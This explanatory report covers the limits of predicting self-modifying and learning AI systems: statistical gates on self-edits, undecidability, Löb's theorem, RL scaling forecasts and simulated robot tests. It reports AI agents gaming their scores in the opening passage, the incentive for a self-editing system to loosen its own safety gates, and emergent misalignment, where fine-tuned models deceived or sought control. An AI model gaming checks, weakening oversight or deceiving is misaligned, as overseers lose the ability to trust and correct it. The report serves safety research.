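Self-rewriting doesn't always make cheating worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often successive agents in one lineage gamed their scores on a kind of programming task that wasn't used to select them. The rate fell from 55% to 39% and then to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. There were only 38 test cases, so the drop from 39% to 32% is a difference of about three cases. The experimenters don't know which rewrites reduced the cheating. Selection on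 one score had changed a behaviour that the score didn't measure, and although the change was welcome here, nobody had a way to predict it.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model and the procedure for choosing parents stay fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor, lets the agent rewrite the procedure that generates its modifications (the last row of the table). Other successors change how or when the search happens. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task. An observer therefore can't assume that Live-SWE-Agent will finish a task with the tools it had at the start.

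### How many edits pass by luck

Even when a system doesn't cheat, a worthless edit can do well on a test by chance. The more edits the system tests, the more likely this is to happen at least once.

Suppose a robot tries 20 edits, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the maker tightens the test so that each worthless edit has only a 0.25% chance, the probability becomes

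1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.049

The total stays under 5%, and it can't exceed 20 × 0.25% = 5% even if the tests aren't independent.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this sum into a rule for self-modification. The maker chooses a lifetime error budget, such as 5%, and each attempted edit uses up part of it, whether or not the edit is accepted. The system freezes the new version and sets aside that edit's share of the budget before it draws fresh test data. It keeps the old version unless the evidence for the new one is strong enough.

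The system can keep its total chance of error within a limit δ, without knowing in advance how many edits it will make, by allowing edit number k an error probability of δ ÷ [k(k + 1)]. For δ = 5%, that is 2.5% for the first edit, 0.83% for the second and about 0.01% for the twentieth, and the sum never exceeds 5%. If the tests are valid and the objective stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every edit the system ever adopts is a real improvement on that objective.

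This guarantee takes a lot of testing. Suppose a rewritten folding program raises the share of good folds from 80% to 90%, and the maker wants an 80% chance of noticing the improvement. About 1,800 pairs of folds, one by each version, are enough at the 5% level, and about 2,760 at the 0.25% level, according to a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple test. More efficient tests would need fewer, but a household robot can't fold thousands of shirts before every edit.

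In one simulation, a program adjusted its own settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When it adopted every change that looked good after eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, none of the 2,000 runs did, and the final success rate was slightly higher, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. When the program used a plain 5% test for each edit, there were also no errors, and it needed fewer comparisons than with the error budget.

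In a second set of simulations, the plain test let through at least one useless edit in 3% to 4% of runs, compared with 0.2% or less under the budget. So useless edits passed far less often than the 5% in the sum above. Almost all of the plain test's extra errors were edits with no effect on performance, and the budget rejected more good edits. Wu and colleagues conclude that the budget isn't always worth using.

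People who have to predict the robot have more reason to want the strict rule. An edit that leaves the score unchanged can still change behaviour, just as the Pong agents kept switching between equally good moves. The owner then has to learn the robot's new habits even though its score hasn't improved.

Wu and colleagues also tried the full procedure on an image classifier. The first proposed update improved accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the system adopted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher during development but showed no gain on fresh data, so the system rejected it. This was only one run with two decisions, so it shows that the procedure works in practice but not how often it would go wrong over years.

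A further proof shows that if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, a system with a fixed lifetime budget will adopt only a finite number of edits. Such a robot would eventually stop changing, although nobody could identify the last edit as the last when it happened.

The guarantee covers average performance on the stated objective, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. It also holds only if the system can't rewrite the tests or the budget. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also keeps its safeguards in parts the agent can't modify. Wu and colleagues build similar tests into a larger agent, SEA (2026), but don't prove that the tests stay safe when the agent's own edits change the situations it meets. Their related system, Safe Harness (2026), also examines which improvements remain possible after an update.

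### When a test score stops being a forecast

A test score is useful only if it predicts how a new version will do on work it hasn't seen. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) works out when a learner that modifies itself can keep relying on such predictions.

The answer depends on how flexible the learner can become. This report measures that flexibility, or capacity, by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples for which a family of rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The family "yes if the shirt weighs more than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. It can produce either answer for a single shirt, but with two shirts of different weights, it can't produce yes for the lighter one and no for the heavier one. A family with a VC dimension of 100 can fit some set of 100 examples perfectly even if the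 answers are random, so a perfect fit to those examples doesn't help predict the answer for the next one.

Let G be the set of all the rules that a learner could ever reach through its own modifications. The theorem states that the learner keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K

The guarantee is that some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough to get close to the best rule in G with high probability, whatever kind of data the world supplies. (The technical name is distribution-free PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct".)

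Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that uses a polynomial to separate points on a line and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems to help. The data at hand can seem to justify each increase. The guarantee holds if the degree has a limit, but without one the learner can adopt rules so flexible that no fixed amount of data is enough.

Checking each version separately isn't sufficient, because a learner that can move among infinitely many families of rules may have unlimited capacity overall, even if each family contains a single rule and so has a VC dimension of zero. The check has to cover G, which is everything the learner could have become, including versions it never adopted. Switching to a different training method within the same family of rules leaves G unchanged, but a new memory or network design can enlarge it.

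The remedy is to let the learner adopt an edit only if the new version stays within a capacity limit fixed beforehand and reduces error on separate validation data by at least a set margin plus an allowance for chance. With high probability, every adopted edit then lowers the true error by at least the margin. Because the allowance covers every version within the limit, the learner can reuse the validation data for many edits, whereas Wu's method requires a fresh sample for each one.

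The two gates also limit how often the learner can change. The number of edits it adopts is at most

(starting error − lowest possible error) ÷ margin

If a robot starts with 30% bad folds, can't get below 10% and must improve by at least 2 percentage points with each edit, it will adopt at most ten edits. Its owner could know this on the first day, which is more than she could know about most self-modifying systems. She still couldn't predict how those edits would change the robot's habits.

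All this assumes that the examples come independently from a source that never changes. A household robot breaks that assumption because its actions affect what it meets next, and the people around it adapt. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Large neural networks often do well on new data even when their capacity is far too high for such guarantees, so a learner without a limit on its capacity may still work well in a particular home. Nobody yet has a good way to calculate the capacity of an agent that can rewrite its tools, memory and code together, which Wang and colleagues call the main open problem.

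*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to correction by people. If a system's capacity grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise. An owner who tells her robot five times not to reach across someone's lap might find that it has learned to avoid only those five laps. This argument rests on the theorem, not on experiments. If the problem did occur, it wouldn't show up in the robot's folding scores.

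The two gates protect the learner only while they stay in place. A system that can edit its rule of change has an incentive to loosen them, because looser gates let through more edits that look like improvements. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having something outside the system enforce them, or requiring that every edit to the gates preserve the capacity limit. That last requirement needs its own protection, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

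## Whether prediction is ruled out in principle

Most obstacles to predicting a learning robot are practical. Its network is huge, the home it works in is messy, and testing it on thousands of shirts before every edit would take too long. Some writers go further and argue that logic or mathematics rules out prediction, however much time and computing power people have. They draw on Rice's theorem about computer programs, Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, Karl Popper's argument about future knowledge, and Löb's theorem about proofs. These arguments rule out different things, most of which a robot's owner doesn't need.

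### Rice's theorem and the harm checker

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly in every case. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. One such property is never moving a robot's arm above an occupied chair. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being shorter than a page.

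Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue from the halting problem that nobody could reliably contain a machine far more intelligent than people. Their four-step proof appeared in the preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which became a journal article in 2021.

1. Containment requires a procedure that takes any program and input and works out whether running it will harm people.
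2. Take any program T, and build a second program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people if and only if T finishes.
4. A harm checker that worked on every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

To apply this to a single machine, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and might receive any program as input. Checking that one machine would then be as hard as checking every program.

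In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) cites Rice's theorem and the argument from greater capability, and concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". He accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

The four steps are valid, and they rule out a universal method, meaning one procedure that is right about every program. They don't show that any particular robot is beyond analysis. Alfonseca and colleagues' own illustration makes this clear. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible on a tape before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. (The difficulty grows quickly, since one six-state program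 found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops.)

Designers also don't have to accept every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers should build systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Its simplest example is an image classifier whose output should lie between 0 and 1. Training alone doesn't ensure this, but a last step that clips the output does, whatever the weights are. Similarly, if every speed command in the laundry robot passes through a step that caps it at 0.25 metres per second, retraining the network can't raise the final command above that limit.

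Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligence. They say formal verification works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But a program in a general-purpose language can still be simple, and a machine can accept any input while its outputs stay within narrow limits. Their objection is stronger for a robot that writes and runs its own code, because the robot could remove the step that clips its outputs unless something it can't change enforces the limit.

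Melo and colleagues also point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may never finish. Checking each answer doesn't automatically cover the loop as a whole. They propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "unknown". Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a gate that must accept or reject each update a system proposes for itself. Suppose one proposed program first works out what the gate will decide about it, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always reaches a decision gets this program wrong. A gate that rejects whatever it can't settle will miss a real improvement here, but that error is less serious than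 accepting a bad update, which it never has to do.

A gate can be perfectly reliable if its designers accept that it will sometimes be too cautious, but Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can always avoid being either too cautious or too permissive. Randomness doesn't help. If a random gate were usually right, a computer could work through every possible sequence of its coin flips and use the results to build an ordinary gate that is always right, which the proof rules out.

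They also show that both guarantees return if the gate considers a limited number of proposals and judges each by a run of limited length, because it can then test every proposal. The guarantees then cover only the score from the limited run. They construct a sequence of updates in which every update raises this score and lowers the true one. A laundry robot could follow the same pattern if its tests lasted an hour and each new version folded faster but wore out the gripper sooner.

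### How much it helps that real machines are finite

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to any real machine, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Running it for long enough therefore reveals everything it will ever do.

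Melo and colleagues raise this reply but think it helps little. The checker needs much more memory than the machine it checks, and an even larger computer would have to check the checker. The number of states is a worse problem, even for a very fast computer that could examine 10¹⁸ states a second.

| Memory of the machine | Number of states | Time to examine them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 bits | about 10²⁴ | about two weeks |
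| 300 bits | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe |
| 1,000,000 bits | about 10³⁰¹,⁰³⁰ | longer still |

Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ states as the limit of what is practical, and 80 bits of memory already have that many. Even 300 bits store only about six words of English, and a robot's policy has billions of weights. The fact that a machine is finite therefore shows only that an answer exists, not that anyone can find it in a practical amount of time.

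However, a proof can cover every state without checking them one at a time. The argument for the clipping step does this because it depends only on the last operation before the motors. Simple structure in the right place, such as this step, is more useful to designers than the fact that memory is finite.

Iden's and Miller's definitions of transparency don't require a universal method of prediction. The owner of the laundry robot wants to anticipate one machine, and she can accept "unknown" as an answer to some questions. Rice's theorem is a bigger problem for a maker who wants software to vet any update that a self-modifying robot might write.

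### Computational irreducibility

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes one step at a time. A cell is black at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. Otherwise it is white. This rule is simple, but it produces patterns so intricate that there seems to be no formula for the millionth row.

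Wolfram observes in *A New Kind of Science* that a useful theory gives the outcome of a system's behaviour with much less work than the system itself performs. An astronomer, for example, can calculate where a planet will be in a century without following every moment of its orbit. He calls a system's behaviour computationally irreducible when no such shortcut exists and the only way to find the outcome is to go through nearly as many steps as the system does.

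Wolfram distinguishes irreducibility from chaos, in which forecasts fail because nobody knows the starting conditions precisely enough. An irreducible system is hard to predict even for someone who knows its rules and starting point exactly. He expects such systems to exist because some simple systems are universal, meaning that they can simulate any other computation. If a predictor could always work faster than a universal system, the system could simulate that predictor, and Wolfram points out that the predictor would then have to work faster than itself.

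Irreducibility also differs from undecidability, which, as Wolfram explains, concerns the final outcome of a computation, perhaps after infinitely many steps. The millionth row of a cellular automaton is never undecidable, since anyone can find it by running a million steps. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* links the two ideas more closely, arguing from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. But a system's next move can be trivial to predict even when its eventual fate is undecidable. For example, nobody may know whether a certain busy-beaver candidate will ever stop, but its next step can be looked up in a small table.

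*Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that Wolfram's book gives examples of irreducible systems but no exact definition. Zwirn and Delahaye supplied one in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), and proved that if a system meets it, no computation can reach the system's nth state faster than simulating the system. *Free agency and determinism* adds that it is uncertain how many functions satisfy a formal definition of this kind. The irreducibility of robot policies therefore remains a conjecture.

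Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that the only way to find out what a large neural network will do with an input is to run it on that input. He compares the network to a program that multiplies numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, people know only that those 120 entries are correct. An ordinary calculator deserves more trust because engineers understand its method and can prove that it works for any pair of numbers. The comparison goes too far, since networks often do well on new inputs and a table of unrelated facts would not. But he is right that passing tests doesn't prove a general property. He proposes enclosing the network in a guardrail that engineers can prove safe.

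### What a copy can and cannot foretell

The natural reply to Wolfram and Worden is to run a copy of the system in advance on a faster computer. Irreducibility means that no steps can be skipped, but the copy can finish them sooner. This is easy for a robot's policy, because each action takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. If a copy of the laundry robot had tomorrow's camera images, it could compute that day's movements in advance.

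A cellular automaton like Rule 110 is closed, so its first row and its rule determine everything that follows, whereas a household robot keeps receiving input from outside. To reproduce the robot's next week exactly, the copy would need every sensor reading in the right order, the same random draws, and the reward for each fold, but nobody has tomorrow's camera images. A small omission matters more if the robot learns as it works, because the copy would then learn something different. This difficulty has little to do with computation. The delivery robot's learning rule needs only one short calculation per trip, but nobody could have foreseen its change of direction without knowing about the trolley.

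Another reply is to ask less detailed questions. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of cellular automata into larger units and looked for a rule that would reproduce the large-scale pattern without the detail. They succeeded with examples from every class in Wolfram's classification, and some of the irreducible systems became reducible when described this way. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room. Each molecule's path is hopelessly complicated, but pressure, volume and temperature are related by the simple law pV = nRT.

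*Mastering Uncertainty* goes too far when it adds that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables. The gas law gives the pressure of a gas, but the paths of the molecules remain as hard to calculate as before. The questions people care about also may not be among the easy ones. The number of shirts a robot folds in a month might be as easy to predict as the pressure of a gas, while the moment its arm first crosses someone's lap might depend on exactly the detail that the grouping removes.

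Irreducibility therefore rules out, at most, an exact forecast that takes less computation than running the system. Transparency doesn't require such a forecast, since people anticipate imminent actions roughly, a second or two ahead, from what they can see. Prediction across updates, however, is limited by missing data, because it means forecasting the effects of experiences the robot hasn't had yet.

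### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

Popper argued that logic alone prevents us from predicting some future knowledge. He was arguing against theories, such as Marx's, that were meant to forecast the course of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) examines his argument.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
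3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper supports the second premise by arguing that people can't know today what they will only know tomorrow. Anyone who could describe next year's discovery in full would already have made it. McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who predicted that population growth would cause mass starvation and was wrong because he couldn't foresee later advances in farming. Popper still accepted some social forecasts, such as those in parts of economics that predict certain developments under stated conditions.

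The argument applies to a robot if "what the robot has learned" replaces human knowledge and "what the robot does" replaces history. The second premise is then the weak point, because the predictor may not be the learner. The owner has known for years that silk slips, so she can predict that a robot new to silk will learn to grip it more firmly. Similarly, a teacher can say in September what her pupils will know by June. Popper had a more formal proof, but it concerns a system predicting itself. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, it concludes that no scientific predictor can predict "its own future results".

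A robot faces a limit in predicting its own learning. If it could correctly simulate everything it would learn next month, it would have those lessons now. It could start using them today, which would change what happens next month.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery without already having that knowledge. It therefore limits an outside observer only when the robot discovers something that she doesn't know either, such as a way of folding fitted sheets that nobody has tried. Even then she can predict some things about the discovery. If the reward favours speed, the new method will probably be faster, although she can't describe the movements in advance.

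Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find Popper's technical arguments unconvincing. One of these arguments concerns whether a computer can predict its own answer to a question that Gödel's theorem makes undecidable. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could build a predictor that responds to all such questions with an error message, and this response would be perfectly predictable.

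They offer a simpler case instead. A predictor must announce whether a machine will output 0 or 1, and the machine reads the announcement and outputs the opposite. The prediction P is correct only if it equals the action A, but A is always not-P, so a correct prediction would have to satisfy

P = not-P

No amount of knowledge or computing power helps the predictor, even though the machine is simple and follows fixed rules, because announcing the prediction affects what the machine does. An observer who keeps her forecast to herself has no difficulty, because she can work out what the predictor will announce and expect the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers point out that scientists can usually ignore the effects of their predictions on events. For example, an astronomer's calculations do not noticeably affect Jupiter's orbit.

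Few people would build a robot to defy forecasts, but a milder effect is likely wherever makers publish predictions. Suppose that the hallway robot would pass on the left 90% of the time if nobody said anything, and that a published forecast changes where people walk. If the maker announces a rate p, the actual rate becomes 0.9 − 0.5p. Announcing 0.9 would produce 0.45, which makes the forecast badly wrong. Announcing 0.6 produces

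0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

and the forecast comes true. Rummens and Cuypers expect that most forecasts which affect their own outcome will have no consistent value. For published rates this seems too pessimistic. By the intermediate value theorem, there is always at least one such value if the actual rate changes smoothly with the announced one. The maker still has to know how people will respond, and that knowledge has to come from data.

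### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A robot that rewrites itself has to judge the next version before handing over control. It can't check every action that version will take, so it has to approve the design without knowing the actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the aim as being able to trust that a future self will pursue the same goals intelligently, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Fallenstein and Soares named this Vingean reflection in 2015.

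Mathematical proof looks like the ideal basis for this trust, but Löb's theorem stands in the way. In plain words, a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. With □P standing for "the system can prove P", the theorem is:

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If the system can prove L, then P."

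1. Suppose the system can prove L. It can then prove "if L is provable, then P", because that is what L means. It can also check its proof of L and so prove that L is provable. Together these give a proof of P.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
3. Suppose the system also proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Combining this with step 2 gives "if L is provable, then P".
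4. That sentence is L, so the system has now proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 3 it proves P.

Suppose the laundry robot is deciding whether to install a successor that uses the same proof system and acts only when it has proved an action safe. The robot could try to reason that the successor will only take actions it has proved safe, and that anything proved safe is safe. Because the robot doesn't know which actions will come up, its system must prove "if this is provably safe, then it is safe" for every action. By Löb's theorem, the system would then also prove that every action is safe, including dropping the iron on someone's foot. A consistent robot therefore can't use this reasoning to approve even an exact copy of itself.

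If the robot trusts its successor without a reason, it avoids the contradiction but runs into what *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. The robot might leave the ironing until tomorrow because it trusts tomorrow's version to do it. Tomorrow's version might do the same, and so might every later one, and the shirts would never be ironed.

One of several partial ways around the obstacle is to start the robot with a strong proof system that has an axiom stating that whatever a certain weaker system proves is true. The robot can then approve a successor that uses the weaker system. But that successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so a robot with ten such levels has none left after ten rewrites.

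Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three standard rules about proof or belief, combined with sentences that refer to themselves. It finds that several logics widely used to model knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow such sentences, and presents two that do not. According to *Embedded Agency*, the positive results on Vingean reflection cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

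Limited computing power doesn't remove the problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with finite memory and speed. This version can also support trust between programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a program that reads its opponent's code, searches for a proof of limited length that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When the program plays against a copy of itself, each search seems to depend on the outcome of the other. The bounded theorem shows that, if the length limit is large enough, both searches succeed and both copies cooperate. Löb's theorem therefore rules out a system's general proof of its own soundness, but still allows proofs about what a similar reasoner will do.

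A Gödel machine would run into this limit if it tried to replace its proof searcher with another that used the same axioms. A robot that adopts updates based on statistical tests avoids it, because the tests only need to give evidence that a new version works, not prove that all its reasoning is sound. The limit doesn't apply to people outside the robot either. An engineer can use stronger axioms than the robot does, prove that the robot's proof system is sound, and approve the successor on that basis. The owner doesn't need such a proof to make forecasts, and it wouldn't help her predict which sleeve the new version will fold first.

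## Forecasting what a learning system will become

Some forecasts of how a robot will behave don't require knowing what it will experience. If every likely sequence of experiences leads to the same final behaviour, the robot's owner can predict that behaviour without predicting the experiences. If the final behaviour does depend on the sequence, some features of it, such as the share of shirts the robot handles successfully, may still follow a regular curve.

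### When every path ends in the same place

The delivery robot's learning rule is a simple case of Q-learning. In the full version, the value of an action moves towards its reward plus the value of the best action available next. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these values end up correct, whatever they were at the start and in whatever order the experiences came, if four conditions hold:

- The program stores a separate number for every action in every situation, and there are finitely many of both.
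- The environment follows fixed probabilities, so the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of leading to each result.
- The robot keeps trying every action in every situation, and never gives one up for good.
- The learning steps shrink towards zero, but slowly enough to correct any error in the starting values.

The rewards must also stay within some limit, and the standard version gives less weight to later rewards. Robots with the same correct values behave the same way once exploration has faded out, unless two actions are equally good.

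Suppose a trolley blocks the left-hand corridor one morning in fifty. Turning left then earns an average of 0.98 × 1.00 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99, slightly more than the 0.98 that turning right always earns. If the robot adjusts its value for turning left by 1/n of the error on its nth trip to the left, that value is the average of all the rewards from turning left so far. It approaches 0.99 whichever mornings the trolley was there, so two robots with different histories both end up turning left. After 200 trips to the left, there is only about a 2% chance that the average is still below 0.98.

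The delivery robot always moves its values a tenth of the way toward the latest result, which breaks the fourth condition, so the values never settle. Each time it meets a trolley, the value of going left drops below the value of going right, and it takes about nine good trips to the left to reverse that.

Shrinking steps make the robot's final behaviour predictable, but they also make it slow to respond when the world changes. Suppose the robot has made 10,000 trips to the left with an average reward of 0.99, and then that corridor is permanently blocked, so every trip earns 0.5. With steps of 1/n, the robot needs 209 bad trips before it prefers the right, compared with one if the steps stay at a tenth. This is why designers of continual learners keep the steps from shrinking towards zero.

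A household robot breaks the other conditions too. Its neural network shares weights between situations, and researchers have known since the 1990s that Q-learning with shared weights can make the values grow without bound in some small problems. Milder failures are more common. For example, simulated cheetahs all learned to run, but each in a different way. The household's habits also change as people adapt to the robot. And no maker would let the robot try every action in every situation, because some actions, such as dropping an iron, are dangerous. A forecast for such a robot therefore has to rely on experience with similar systems.

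### Scores that follow a curve

Most of that experience comes from language models, whose makers want to know what a long training run will achieve before they pay for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve to forecast the results of reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the computing used so far, R(C) is the share of problems the model then solves, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the highest share the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing that brings half of the eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the main run, B was 1.70. Doubling the computing from C_mid therefore takes the model from 50% to about 76% of its eventual gain, and doubling again takes it to about 91%.

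The main run trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematical problems. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and let the run continue to 100,000. They measured progress on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The fitted curve gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that differed by at most 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues take 0.02 as the margin of error. A larger model also followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

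That forecast is impressive, but it depended on choices a forecaster could get wrong. When the experimenters fitted a power law, the usual curve for earlier stages of training, to the same first half, it gave a ceiling of 1.0. The training method also had to be stable, and they found a stable one only by trying many variants in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their starting method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers ran over the length limit. The forecasting formula can't represent such a breakdown, because its curve never turns down.

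In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) set a harder test by forecasting scores on kinds of problems that the model had not trained on. They fitted curves to 200 training steps and extended them to step 350, at nearly twice the computing. Forecasts of mathematics scores and of the average across all tests held up well. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable, and scores on single tests varied more than the average. One run kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of computing while another levelled off, so the forecaster would also have needed to know in advance which shape to expect.

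Cheng and colleagues also found that a model's strategies can change considerably while its score changes smoothly. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before training and another 16 after, then sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, all 16 original answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a binary search. Across all questions, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy missing from the original 16, although the original model might have produced it in a larger sample. No one could have inferred these changes from the forecast of the score. If a robot changed strategy, people would see it move differently.

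Results are similar for ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the final score from a description of the data and a short trial run. On 370 new runs, 95.1% of the forecasts were within 3 percentage points of the actual score, though all the runs used the same 7-billion-weight model.

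These results may not fully apply to robots. The language models practised on a fixed set of problems whose answers a program could check. That setting is much closer to the conditions for convergence than a kitchen is. Physical Intelligence's robots also give some reason for caution, because a line through their first two box-assembly results would have predicted a decline instead of the eventual doubling.

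### Trying a robot policy in generated video

For robots, the most direct evidence concerns a policy that already exists but has not yet run on a robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested such policies inside Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator. The team first trained Veo further on recordings of robots. Given the current view from a robot's four cameras and a planned sequence of arm positions, Veo could then generate the views that would follow. The policy chooses its next movements from these generated views, Veo generates the result, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

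The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tabletop tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. A robot maker could therefore use it to choose the better of two versions, but not to tell customers how often that version will succeed.

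The team then took the best version and altered the scene with a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least and the unfamiliar object the most. Its success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.86. For each condition, the team also found the largest real gap in success rate between it and any condition the simulator had wrongly ranked above or below it. These gaps averaged 6 percentage points.

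Some of the forecasts concerned particular behaviours. In one generated video, the policy had to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana. In another, it was told to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand. The Gemini Robotics Team rebuilt the dangerous scenes with props, and the real robot did what the simulated one had done. So simulation can reveal a specific danger before release, at least when someone has thought to include the hazard in the scene. But these examples were selected, so they don't show how many dangers the simulator misses.

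In generated video, objects also sometimes appear from nowhere, contact with small objects often looks wrong, and eight-second clips are too short to show a robot folding a shirt. Rare events would be hard to rule out even with a perfect simulator. If 80 trials pass without an accident, a maker can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3.7% per trial.

The larger limit is that the policy had finished learning before the forecast began. A maker that releases frozen policies can still use this method, testing next month's version this month and telling the laundry robot's owner what will change before the update. But a robot that learns all day has no finished version to test in advance.

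### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security flaws, although nobody in the examples had asked for insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code with an openly educational purpose. The second result suggests that the flaws alone weren't responsible. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what the developers intended.

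Betley and colleagues came across emergent misalignment by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, calls the effect surprising and found it again after fine-tuning on bad advice in several fields. It also appeared after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice, which is relevant here because robots learn from reward too. Further training on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

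Later work offers several explanations. The OpenAI paper traces the effect to features inside the model that correspond to personas, such as a malicious character. The narrow training strengthens these features. *Follow the Gradient* describes research in which a general tendency to misbehave was a more stable result of training than misbehaviour confined to one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects to explanations that treat models like people, and looks instead at how similar the model's internal representations of the training examples and the later questions are.

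These accounts are hard to compare because each relies on different models, data and training methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear why the effect spreads so widely. It also reports that the training data affect the kind of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things directly.

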